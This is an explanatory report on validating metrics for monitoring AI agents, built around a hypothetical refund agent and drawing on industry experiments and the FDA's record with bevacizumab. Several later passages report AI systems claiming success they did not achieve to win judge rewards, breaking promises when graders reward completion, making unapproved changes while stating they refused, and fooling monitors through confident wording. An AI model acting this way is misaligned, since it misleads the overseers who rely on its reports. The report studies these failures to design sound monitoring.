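*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published comparison to the refund agent, an agent at the bank Nubank that helps customers whose payment cards haven't arrived. The team used model judges to detect specific failures, such as not asking for a full delivery address. They compared ten versions of the agent with the original in live use and plotted the change in the average failure rate measured by the judges against the change in customer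 satisfaction.

The two moved together. In the two best versions, the failure rate fell by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and satisfaction rose by about 37. A version with little improvement in the judges' scores had almost no gain in satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient, and there are several reasons for caution:

- Ten versions are few, and all the comparisons share one baseline, so an error in the baseline would affect every point.
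- The original agent could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer. Later versions could track and reissue cards, so the graph mixes large additions with small edits.
- The team used the judges' scores to screen out weak versions, so the graph can't show how those versions would have done with customers.

The relationship between a judge's score and satisfaction varied among Nubank's other agents. For an agent that helps customers with overdue debt, the failure rate fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For one that answers questions about credit limits, two failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The judges applied different criteria to each agent, so Nubank would have to measure the relationship separately for each.

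The outcome measures are imperfect too. Gupta and colleagues report customer satisfaction and the share of customers served without a human, but neither directly measures whether the card arrived. They also warn that a team can raise satisfaction with an agent by transferring its hardest cases to people.

After Nubank's team optimised the judges' instructions, different judge models agreed closely with one another, with a kappa as high as 0.95. Such agreement suggests that the instructions are clear, but not that the verdicts predict outcomes. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a paper from a company that sells judgements of web page designs, Dooskin (2026) compared judges' verdicts with the results of 330 real A/B tests. Judges with different models or instructions agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, but each agreed with the actual winners at only about 0.2. The judges probably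 applied the same criteria for a good page.

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe a larger test from Meta in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. They tried to predict how changes to a conversational assistant would affect users' engagement over seven days. They ran each version on the same 4,832 examples, and a classifier estimated from each reply whether the user would return within six hours. They then used a formula derived from past experiments to convert differences in this score into predicted effects on engagement.

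The team fixed the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It measured success by F1, which here combines the share of definite predictions that were right with the share of significant effects the system found.

| | F1 | Predictions in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score alone | 34.3% | 31 |
| Score converted with the formula | 81.1% | 0 |

The classifier was the same in both rows, so the improvement came from learning how past differences in its score corresponded to real effects. Li and colleagues made every prediction before the experiment ran, but they chose their method of analysis after seeing the results, and many comparisons had a version in common. Agreement was also weaker when the two versions used models of similar capability, which may mean that part of the overall success came from pooling large and small changes. Engagement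 is also a doubtful measure of an assistant's work, because users may return when the first answer didn't help, as they did during the bug at Bing.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Online businesses used surrogates in experiments before model judges existed, mainly to avoid waiting for long-term results. In 2019 the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index, which combines several early outcomes into a prediction of a later one. Analysts fit the index to past data, then compare its average between the two arms of a new experiment.

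Like other surrogates learned from past data, the index fails if the treatment affects the late outcome directly. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* explains that several early outcomes together are more likely than a single one to capture the whole effect.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a simple surrogate index at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used 14 days of data to predict the 63-day results of 1,098 test arms. The early and late analyses led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. About 79% of the late results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right that often, which makes the 95% less impressive than it sounds.

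Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit after 63 days, and none proved significantly harmful. Those launches would have included 65% of all the changes that had a significant benefit. Because the shorter tests take less than a quarter of the time, Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the missed benefits by running about 53% more tests.

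Netflix had favourable conditions because its surrogate was an earlier measurement of the outcome it was meant to predict, and was used only for changes to its recommendation algorithms. Practitioners quoted in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) expect such surrogates to do worse for rare, one-off events and for new or radically changed products. A refund is a one-off event, so the retailer is in a worse position than Netflix.

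Netflix later used its past experiments to choose between metrics as well. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how analysts selected 123 past tests that resembled the ones they expected to run. They estimated how much Netflix would have gained by following each candidate metric, and the company adopted the new metric that had the largest estimated gain.

### Four levels of checks at Meta

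A score can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the relationship between effects, such as an unrepresentative set of known outcomes. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe software that Meta uses to check surrogates, which they call proxies, at four levels:

- **Representativity:** do the cases with known outcomes resemble the whole population?
- **Unit:** does the surrogate match the outcome in individual cases?
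- **Estimate:** does the surrogate lead to the same overall figure as the outcome within one experiment or population?
- **Domain:** does the relationship hold across experiments, periods or places?

The software recommends a correction for each kind of failure that can be corrected. If the known cases are unrepresentative, analysts can give more weight to the under-represented ones. If the surrogate is consistently too high, they can estimate the error from cases with known outcomes and subtract it. If the surrogate fails to distinguish good cases from bad ones, no correction will fix it, and the team has to replace it.

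Darmon and colleagues report six applications: customers' failure to pay, mobile app performance, conversions (such as purchases) that take 21 days to record, types of user account, scams, and ad quality. Teams accepted a surrogate in four, in one case after adjusting it. These four support about 7,500 experiments a year, about 7,000 of them on the late conversions. For scams and ad quality, the teams rejected every candidate. Rejecting the ad-quality candidates prevented Meta from training a personalisation model on biased outcomes. These six examples were chosen by the software's developers, so they don't show how often surrogates fail in general.

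In the nonpayment case, the true outcome takes more than 60 days to observe, but a machine learning model predicts it immediately. Meta compared the predicted and actual effects of 27 test versions from 22 past experiments. The model was poor at predicting how much individual customers would fail to pay, but it predicted the effects of the test versions well. The R² was 0.82 and the slope was 0.98, so a one-point predicted effect corresponded to an actual effect of about one point. A team that checked only the predictions for individual customers might have rejected a useful surrogate.

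The predicted and actual effects had the same sign in 23 of the 27 versions. With so few, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere from about 66% to 96%, and some of the four mismatches may be noise in the actual outcome. Predictions for versions left out of the fitting were also too inaccurate to show the size of an effect. Meta therefore uses the model to decide whether a change helps or harms, and waits for the actual outcome when the size matters. (Darmon and colleagues altered the reported figures slightly for confidentiality, while preserving their relative sizes.)

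The scam case failed at the first level. Meta wanted to know what share of more than a million accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts and classed 31.9% as scams, but these accounts came from a queue in which suspicious accounts were heavily overrepresented. After weighting the accounts to resemble the whole population, the estimate was 3.0%, and even that was unreliable because a small group of accounts carried much of the weight.

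The three candidate surrogates, one based on human review and two on language models, agreed well with the experts on the reviewed accounts, but after weighting, they detected only 17% to 32% of scams. Correcting the human-review surrogate with the unweighted expert labels gave an estimate of 10.7%, more than three times the weighted figure. This correction relied on the reviewed accounts being typical, so the estimate kept the bias of the review queue.

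The retailer would make the same mistake if it checked the ledger only when customers complained. Staff would find many failed refunds this way, but a metric that matched the ledger in those cases might still miss failures among customers who never complained.

### With only a few past changes

Most teams that run agents have far fewer than 200 comparable experiments. With ten past changes, a score with no predictive value will show an R² of 0.4 or more by chance about one time in twenty. Darmon and colleagues treat checks across fewer than five experiments as unreliable and recommend special methods for calculating uncertainty when there are fewer than about 30.

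Associations measured over a short record can be unstable, as they were for GitHub's Copilot coding assistant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with live results in two phases of the project, and one of the associations changed sign between phases. For another pair of measures, the 95% interval for the rank correlation ran from −0.95 to −0.09 in one phase and from −0.92 to +0.34 in the other. GitHub's team treats these results as hypotheses and doesn't claim that its offline scores can rank new versions.

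A team in this position can still use a score to decide which changes to test first, and run an A/B test before releasing any of them. A live test also captures changes in users' behaviour, since people may write different requests once they learn what a new model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that when this happens, a comparison on a fixed set of requests can rank two models differently from a live test.

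The team can also measure the true outcome directly in a random sample, and use its cheap metric to make the estimate more precise. This method, called prediction-powered inference, needs no past changes. The estimate is

metric for all cases + (true outcome in the sample − metric in the sample)

Suppose the retailer checks only 500 random requests from version B's week because matching refunds to the ledger takes staff time. The agent reported completion for 95.0% of all 10,000 requests. In the sample, it reported completion for 94.8%, and 78.4% of the refunds were correct. Adjusting the full week's reported rate by the difference found in the sample gives an estimate of 95.0 + (78.4 − 94.8) = 78.6%, close to the true 79%.

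The completion reports improve precision only a little here. If version B reported every correct refund, the standard error would fall from 1.8 points for the sample alone to about 1.65, equivalent to checking about 600 requests instead of 500. A metric that tracked the ledger more closely would save more checks. With 500 checks per version, the standard error of the difference between A and B would still be about 2 points, as large as the difference itself, so the retailer would have to check many more requests.

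A poor metric can make the basic formula less precise than using the sample of true outcomes alone. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026) avoid this in *Predictions as Surrogates* by learning from the sample how the metric relates to the outcome, then relying on the metric only as far as it helps. In large samples, their estimate is at least as precise as one from the true outcomes alone. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) applies a similar idea to model judges, converting their scores into expected outcomes and testing whether the conversion still holds for a new version.

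The team should also record each comparison, including the kind of change, its effects on the metric and the true outcome, and the standard error of each effect. It should measure the true outcome for some changes that did badly on the metric, because a record of only those that did well would make it hard to judge how well the metric predicts the true outcome.

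## Why can a validated metric stop working once decisions rest on it?

A team that has validated its metric on past changes can start to release some new ones based on that metric alone. Each release saves an experiment, but the team doesn't measure the outcome, so it can't tell whether the metric still predicts it. Meanwhile, the relationship between metric and outcome may weaken because developers optimise the metric or replace the agent they validated it on.

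### Releases without results

In Schultzberg's hypothetical support-agent example, the team releases a change without an A/B test if the change raises the offline score by at least 2.94 points. If increases that large stop helping customers, the team won't see it in A/B tests, because it doesn't run them on those changes.

Schultzberg proves that no statistical test on the remaining data can reveal such a failure. The proof compares two worlds. In one, the score predicts the outcome as the team's record suggests. The other is identical below the release limit, but above it a change harms customers with probability r, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and otherwise helps them. The team sees every change's score but only the tested changes' outcomes, and these data have the same distribution in both worlds. Any test will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both, even if r is 1 and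 every release does harm. The team can still fit a line to the changes it tests and extend it past the limit, but it can't check whether the line holds there.

Schultzberg's remedy is the audit experiment, an A/B test of a random sample of the changes that the team would otherwise release untested. Random sampling makes the audited changes representative of all such releases. In the example, the audited changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and the team can check this prediction against the audit results. The audit doesn't have to delay a release, because both can run at the same time, with the audit limited to a small share of users.

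A simulation shows how much difference audits can make. The team considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, once a change's true gain on the score exceeds 2 points, each further point reduces its expected benefit to customers by 0.08 points. Without audits, the team went on releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them failed to help customers, against a promised maximum of 10%. A monitor that used only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the team audited 40% of its releases, the monitor detected it in 96% of runs, with a median delay of 3.5 periods. (This failure also affected a few of the tested changes, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it, but the signal was too weak to be much use.)

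Auditing 40 per cent of 19 releases gives about eight audits per period, so detection typically took around 27 audited changes. A retailer that released eight changes a year on the metric alone and audited 40 per cent of them would need more than eight years to reach 27 audits. Small teams must therefore rely more on checking individual cases. They can lose those data too, for example if the retailer no longer checks the ledger when its agent reports a completed refund.

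### Choosing the highest score

Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

- Regressional: the metric correlates imperfectly with the goal, so choosing a high score partly means choosing a lucky error.
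- Extremal: very high scores lie outside the range in which the correlation held.
- Causal: raising the metric doesn't raise the goal, because the two were related for some other reason.
- Adversarial: someone games the metric.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. This formula helps separate the effect of selection from the effect of changed behaviour. A team that picks the best-scoring version is partly picking noise. If the retailer tests 20 equally good wordings of its agent's instructions, and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. This happens without any agent responding to the metric, and a fresh test of the winning version would remove the exaggeration.

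How much harm optimizing a metric does depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a metric that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and among those scores a higher one can go with a worse result.

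### When training rewards a claim of success

Training can teach an agent to exploit a judge's biases, and a new test with the same judge won't remove that error. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described models as too weak to actively manipulate a metric but warned that this could change. Several 2026 studies examined whether rewarding models for appearing to succeed teaches them to claim success.

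Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example in *OPD Before RL*. They trained small models to answer science questions using reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they earn high rewards. A model judge set the reward by comparing each answer with a list of criteria. Before this stage, one model had learned from fixed example answers, and another had written its own answers while learning to match a stronger model's word choices.

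After 600 steps, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses for describing their own correctness, structure or compliance with the criteria. One response to a physics problem received a perfect score after stating that it covered the full derivation and met the criteria. When Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged responses without giving credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The phrase search flagged only 1.7% of the second model's responses, and its score barely changed (0.894 to 0.889).

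The same kind of reward therefore led to very different behaviour depending on the earlier training. The size of the fall may also depend on the judge and the stage of training. In the main comparison, a different judge had to quote supporting text before giving credit, and models trained on example answers still scored 0.682 and 0.815.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a model that learns to simulate an agent's environment. The model began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which raised the judge's scores. The developers responded by basing part of the reward on a rule-based check that the judge's biases could not affect.

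Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how large the reward for an unchecked claim can be before training favours bluffing. In one of their tasks, a model sees a faulty program. It can call the program correct, which always earns a reward b because nobody checks. Or it can call the program faulty and give an input on which it fails, which earns r if a checker confirms the failure. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, honesty pays better on average when

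p × r / b > 1

One of the code models found a valid input in 73.5% of its attempts before training. If both answers earned the same reward, the ratio would be 0.735, and training would favour the bluff. Correct programs also pull the model towards answering "correct". This pull is strong early in training and then fades, so some runs just above the threshold became less honest before they recovered.

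Across seven combinations of model and task, covering logic, code and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed (ended with honesty of 20% or less). Some runs with ratios slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model got better at finding valid evidence before bluffing became dominant. When the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run with a ratio below 1 collapsed. Rewarding the honest answer too much also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

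The refund agent would face a similar choice after a failed payment. It could report completion, or report failure and give the bank's rejection code. If it could find the right code 70% of the time, reporting failure would earn more on average only if the reward for a confirmed failure report were more than 1.43 times the reward for an unchecked completion report. The exact threshold may not carry over from these experiments, which used small models and short tasks, but the calculation shows why equal rewards can favour a false report.

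*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, OpenAI's o3. The researchers took an early and a late checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from capability training that included no safety training, and further trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the system that grades the model rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The model then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

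| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied. The experiment suggests that training increased the model's sensitivity to the grader, but it doesn't measure how often the released o3 makes false claims.

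The other experiments also do not show how much of the false success in deployed agents comes from training. Smyth and colleagues measured agents' false claims about file reviews but did not test their cause. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the overselling its author saw in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mainly to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. That is an informed conjecture based on one person's use of the models for unusually difficult work. Still, the experiments establish that the mechanism is real, which is reason enough not to reward an agent for unchecked completion reports.

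A retailer that never trains a model can create similar pressure by repeatedly keeping whichever instructions produce the most completion reports. It will keep wordings that make the agent report success more readily, along with those that make it succeed more often.

### A new agent is a new treatment

A metric can also fail when nobody has optimised for it, because its validation covers only the kind of agent the team tested. Suppose the retailer's payment tool confirms a payment only after the bank has accepted it. The retailer then installs a faster tool that confirms a payment as soon as it joins a queue. The agent's reports look the same, but they are now weaker evidence that the customer will be paid.

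Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe the equivalent problem in medicine in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*. An AI model can learn from untreated patients to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors could then estimate a treatment's effect by comparing the model's predictions before and after treatment. As with any surrogate, the estimate would be wrong if the treatment changed the risk in ways the recording misses, and the model's accuracy on untreated patients can't rule that out. Dean and colleagues correct such bias with prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of observed outcomes.

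The metric needs a new validation when the refund agent gets a new model, a new tool or a new rule about when to report completion, since each could change what a report means. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions probably doesn't require one. The old validation record can help in planning the new checks but can't replace them.

### Bevacizumab: approval on a promise

Under its accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness based on its effect on an unproven surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

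In *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*, Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) trace the history of bevacizumab (Avastin), a drug that restricts the blood supply to tumours. FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in February 2008 on the basis of one trial, E2100, although the agency's advisers had voted five to four against approval. In the trial, adding bevacizumab to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel extended median progression-free survival, the time patients live without their cancer getting worse, by 5.5 months, but did not significantly extend patients' lives. Doctors and patients knew who was receiving the drug, which could have influenced their judgement of its effects.

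Two more trials combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. Progression-free survival improved by only 0.9 to 2.9 months, and overall survival again did not improve significantly. In pooled data from the three trials, 37% of patients on bevacizumab had severe, life-threatening or fatal adverse events, compared with 23% on chemotherapy alone.

The different chemotherapy may explain part of the smaller benefit, but probably not all of it. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* describes a later trial that repeated E2100's combination of bevacizumab and paclitaxel. Patients on the combination went 11.0 months without progression, much as in E2100, but those on paclitaxel alone went 8.8 months, far longer than before, so the gain shrank to about two months.

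In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 to revoke the approval. The manufacturer, Genentech, requested a hearing, and FDA did not complete the withdrawal until November 2011. About 17,000 women had been taking the drug for breast cancer when the process began, and analysts put the potential loss of sales at nearly $1 billion. Many of the patients who testified credited bevacizumab with their survival. One speaker described women who had suffered severe bleeding and said that such patients don't come to testify.

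The withdrawal did not bar doctors from prescribing the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer, said it would continue to pay for it. But many doctors had already responded to the evidence. In a study of 122 cancer practices, the drug's use for breast cancer had fallen by 63% before the withdrawal.

Vitry and colleagues also quote Ralph D'Agostino, an FDA adviser at the time of the approval, who feared that solid data on overall survival would become harder to obtain if progression-free survival became the standard basis for approval. Schultzberg's support team has the same difficulty when it releases changes on its score alone.

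### How many approvals were confirmed

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed all 166 accelerated approvals granted for cancer treatments from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were unresolved.

Regular approval doesn't necessarily mean that patients live longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a significant gain in overall survival. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed a significant improvement. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* similarly reports evidence of longer survival for 27 of 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, no such evidence for 30, and an unknown effect for 33. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes the criticism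 that some confirmatory trials still measure a surrogate. A retailer would repeat that weakness if it tried to confirm completion reports with a model judge that reads the same log.

Conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, compared with 5.59 years when it was not. Part of that gap exists simply because a trial that has started has less left to do. Companies may also start trials earlier for drugs they expect to succeed.

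In December 2022, Congress gave FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards, but it is too early to judge the effect. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports 31 US withdrawals of cancer approvals by August 2025. It also reports that 18 of 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation had missed their trial deadlines, which shows that missing a deadline doesn't automatically end an approval. The figure can't show whether the new power works, because many of those drugs were probably approved before the reform.

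### Making a later check binding

The retailer might release version B because completion reports rose, and promise to check the ledger later. Judging by the drug record, it would probably do better to start that check before the release, for example by keeping a random tenth of requests on version A. It would then have a fair comparison from the first day and would not have to arrange one later.

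It should also write down in advance which ledger result would reverse the decision, because people who already like a new version will be tempted to argue for a lower standard. When later trials of bevacizumab showed a smaller benefit, even specialists disagreed about whether that justified withdrawal.

Most importantly, the refund agent should revert to version A on a fixed date unless the ledger supports keeping version B. Bevacizumab kept its approval while FDA and Genentech argued, so delay favoured the product. A default return to version A gives the team that wants version B a reason to finish the check. Reverting requires a working copy of version A and someone outside the agent's team who controls the switch.

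### What 59 correct refunds can prove

A check of individual cases can be quite small. Suppose the retailer chooses 59 of an agent's completion reports at random, and the ledger confirms every one. If 5% of all the reports were false, the chance of this result would be about

0.95^59 ≈ 0.0485

By the same reasoning as for a week without safety incidents, the retailer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the reports are false. Fifty-eight correct cases would not be quite enough, because 0.95^58 is about 0.051, which is above 0.05. Ruling out a false-report rate of p or more with the same confidence requires ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) correct cases, rounded up, which is 29 for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

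The calculation works for 1,000 reports or 100,000. It also works when many runs fail for the same reason, provided that the conclusion covers only the reports the retailer sampled from. To extend the conclusion to next week's reports, the retailer must also assume that the agent and its requests will stay much the same.

Version A, where at least one report in ten is false, has at most a 0.2% chance of passing by getting all 59 cases right. But a fairly good agent, with a 2% false-report rate, would pass only 30% of the time. The retailer could instead plan to check 93 cases and allow one error, which supports the same conclusion. It has to choose the plan beforehand, because if it starts with 59 cases and adds more only after finding an error, a bad agent gets a second chance to pass and the confidence falls below 95%.

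The cases must also come from all the reported successes. Suppose customers complain about 500 of version B's 9,500 reported refunds, mostly because they are impatient, and the retailer checks 59 of these complaints at random. If all 59 refunds arrived, the retailer has learned that fewer than 5% of the reports with complaints are false. The overall rate is

(500 / 9,500) × rate with complaints + (9,000 / 9,500) × rate without complaints

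and the audit gives no information about the second rate. All of version B's 1,600 or more false reports could be among the 9,000 cases that nobody checked.

The retailer hasn't tested whether complaints correlate with failed refunds, so the cases without complaints may not be safer. The same objection applies to cases flagged by a model judge.

Flagged cases are still worth checking because checking them can uncover errors quickly. Suppose the retailer checks all 500 complaints and finds 200 false reports, then checks 59 random cases from the other 9,000 and finds none. With 95% confidence, fewer than 450 of those 9,000 reports are false, so the overall rate of false reports is below 650 / 9,500, or 6.8%.

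The retailer should draw the random sample only after the agent has made its reports, so that neither the agent nor the staff can treat the audited cases differently. It also needs a new sample whenever it changes the agent in a way that could alter what a completion report means.

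## What should be required of a metric used to monitor an agent?

Medicine's rules for surrogates come from trials where the true outcome may take years to appear. The refund agent handles 10,000 requests a week, and the ledger shows the result of each one after seven days. The same statistics apply to both, but agents differ from drugs in five ways that affect how much evidence a team should require for a metric.

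### Where agents differ from drugs

The most important difference from medicine is how soon the true outcome is known. A team that can read it from a database within days can skip most of the work of validating a surrogate, but it also needs a better reason than a drug company does to base decisions on one. Where an agent's mistakes take months to surface, as they can in insurance, the medical rules apply in full.

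Random assignment is also much easier with agents than with drugs. Gupta and colleagues launched each variant of Nubank's card-delivery agent on 1% of customer traffic and then raised the share. A drug company would need a new trial with new patients for each variant. Because a team can withdraw a bad version within minutes, it can accept weaker evidence before a small release than a regulator would before approving a drug, provided any harm is reversible.

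The requirements are stricter for agents because agents change often. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but an agent may get a new model or tool every month. When Nubank's engineers built a variant of their agent on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, it no longer looked up a customer's data before replying unless its instructions told it to. GPT-4.1 had inferred that step from the context. A confident reply from the new agent was therefore weaker evidence than the same reply from the old one, until one added instruction fixed the problem. The GPT-5 variant did better with customers.

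Copies of an agent also tend to fail together, so any claim that harm is rare needs more evidence. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured this tendency in nine models that attempted 20 tasks in a simulated company, usually 8 or 16 times each. A program compared the database before and after each run to find unauthorised changes. No model did damage on every attempt at a task. The correlation between runs of the same model on the same task was 0.12 in one group of models and 0.21 in another. At those values, 10,000 requests of 100 equally common kinds would provide only about as much evidence as 450 to 750 independent requests. These figures are rough because they mix differences between models with differences between tasks. Because the copies share a model, though, a team can repair a known fault in all of them at once.

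Finally, agents may respond to being measured. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. An agent's wording can also mislead the monitor. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, which changed roughly 20 to 25% of the verdicts from both text classifiers and model judges. A team therefore has to check real work after the agent has finished it and can't rely on metrics that depend on the agent's choice of words.

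### Seven requirements

These differences and the earlier failures suggest seven requirements. Some are inferences that still need testing, and the list is not an established standard, because validated methods for monitoring AI are still at an early stage.

| Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Name a true outcome and a time limit | Medical practice |
| Check the state of the system directly where possible | Studies of agents |
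| Show that effects on the metric predict effects on the outcome | Medical practice, since adapted to AI products |
| State the metric's scope, and let it lapse when the agent changes | Medical practice for the scope, inference for the automatic lapse |
| Measure safety separately, with a known detection rate | Medical practice for the separation, inference for the detection rate |
| Audit a random sample of reported successes | Research on monitoring AI products |
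| Use liveness only to detect failure | Inference from studies of silent failures |

**A metric should have a named outcome with a time limit**, so that a team can't choose how it defines success after seeing the results. Manyara and colleagues' checklist for trials illustrates the detail required. In one trial, the surrogate is the average change in daytime systolic blood pressure two months after random assignment, and the target outcomes are stroke, coronary heart disease, heart failure and death. The retailer's outcome could be the share of valid requests for which the ledger shows, after seven days, one payment of the right amount to the right customer.

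A metric's definition has to specify the denominator, meaning which cases are counted. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which concerns robots that run experiments, recommends counting every attempt that meets the starting condition, including interrupted ones, and recording unfinished follow-up as pending. Suppose an agent abandons 2,000 difficult refund requests and pays 7,200 of the other 8,000 correctly. Its success rate is 72% across all requests, but 90% if the abandoned ones are left out.

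Some outcomes are disputed. Two employees may disagree about whether a worn coat qualifies for a refund, and no database can resolve that. Gupta and colleagues had three analysts label each conversation and took the majority view. A team should also report how often its reviewers disagreed. If they judge 255 of 300 refund decisions correct and 30 wrong but can't agree on 15, the success rate in the sample lies between 85% and 90%. If two versions of the agent differ by less than those five percentage points, the metric can't show which is better.

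**The metric should check the system's state directly** so that false successes aren't counted as real ones. In one of Khurdi's tasks, an agent must wait for a board's approval before making a change. One family of models made the change while stating that it had refused, so anyone who graded the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. A failed run can also look normal at the end. In 84% of the failed coding and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step was correct when judged on its own.

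A program can often do this checking without a model judge. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* grades runs from the final databases, the log of tool calls and the agent's messages, so researchers can store the runs and grade them again later. Its checks also cover repeating an action that has already succeeded, an error that matters for refunds. If every payment includes its request number, a program can find customers who were paid twice.

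The usual objection is the amount of work involved. Darmon and colleagues found that most of the work at Meta was bringing the data together. Often nobody had logged the surrogate in advance, or it was stored in a different system from the outcome and staff had to reconstruct the link. Once the data were together, the analysis ran in a single notebook. The retailer can avoid much of this work by adding the request number to each payment before launching the agent.

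A team that wants to release changes based on a metric alone needs **evidence about effects**, which comes from past changes for which it measured both the metric and the outcome. This evidence prevents the error that doctors made with haematocrit, which predicted survival among patients although raising it increased deaths. *Evaluating for the long term* states that nobody can validate a surrogate that combines several metrics without running some long experiments. To learn such a surrogate from experiments alone, a team needs at least as many experiments as the surrogate has components.

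A good record can still mislead a team that edits a version until it barely passes. In Schultzberg's support-agent example, the average risk that a release fails to help customers is about half the permitted 10%, because the risk for most released changes is well below that limit. If the team stops improving each version as soon as it passes, the average will rise towards 10%.

A metric should be approved only for a stated scope, and the approval should lapse when the agent changes in ways outside that scope. This prevents a team from applying old evidence to what is effectively a new agent. *Evaluating for the long term* gives the example of a surrogate learned from old notification experiments, which can become outdated as the notifications change. For the refund agent, the scope might be "changes to the wording of instructions, with the current model and payment tool". If the team replaced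 the model or the tool, it would have to check the metric again before relying on it.

Medical regulators already ask for something similar. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) points to FDA guidance on change control plans, in which the maker of an AI-based device states in advance what it will change and how it will test each change. Agent researchers have given this problem much less attention. Of the 262 papers mapped in the review, 105 mainly concerned behaviour and only 14 concerned whether a system stays valid over time, though these counts don't measure the papers' quality. The automatic lapse goes further than the medical practice, but it avoids a repeat of bevacizumab's long withdrawal, because the approval ends without anyone having to win an argument first.

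**A metric should be paired with separate safety measures that have a known detection rate.** Without them, a team might take a high success rate or a log with no reported problems as evidence of safety. Trials that use surrogate endpoints are often too small to reveal harm, and tests of agents can be even smaller. In the 13 combinations of model and task where Khurdi found damage, a single run missed it 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a team would need 18 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

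A team can estimate its monitor's detection rate by planting known faults. Suppose the retailer inserts 50 fake leaks of card details into copies of its logs and the monitor finds 40. The estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. A week of 10,000 independent runs without an alert would rule out leak rates above about 375 per million, or about 450 if the true detection rate is only 66%. Planted leaks may be easier to find than real ones, so the team should vary them and add any real leak the monitor missed.

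**Random audits of reported successes** prevent a metric from failing unnoticed in cases that nobody examines, as Meta's scam detectors did outside the review queue. The share to audit depends on how often the team relies on the metric. Schultzberg points out that a team that releases many changes on the metric alone learns enough from a low audit rate. A team that releases few this way has to audit a large share of them, but the metric was saving it few experiments anyway.

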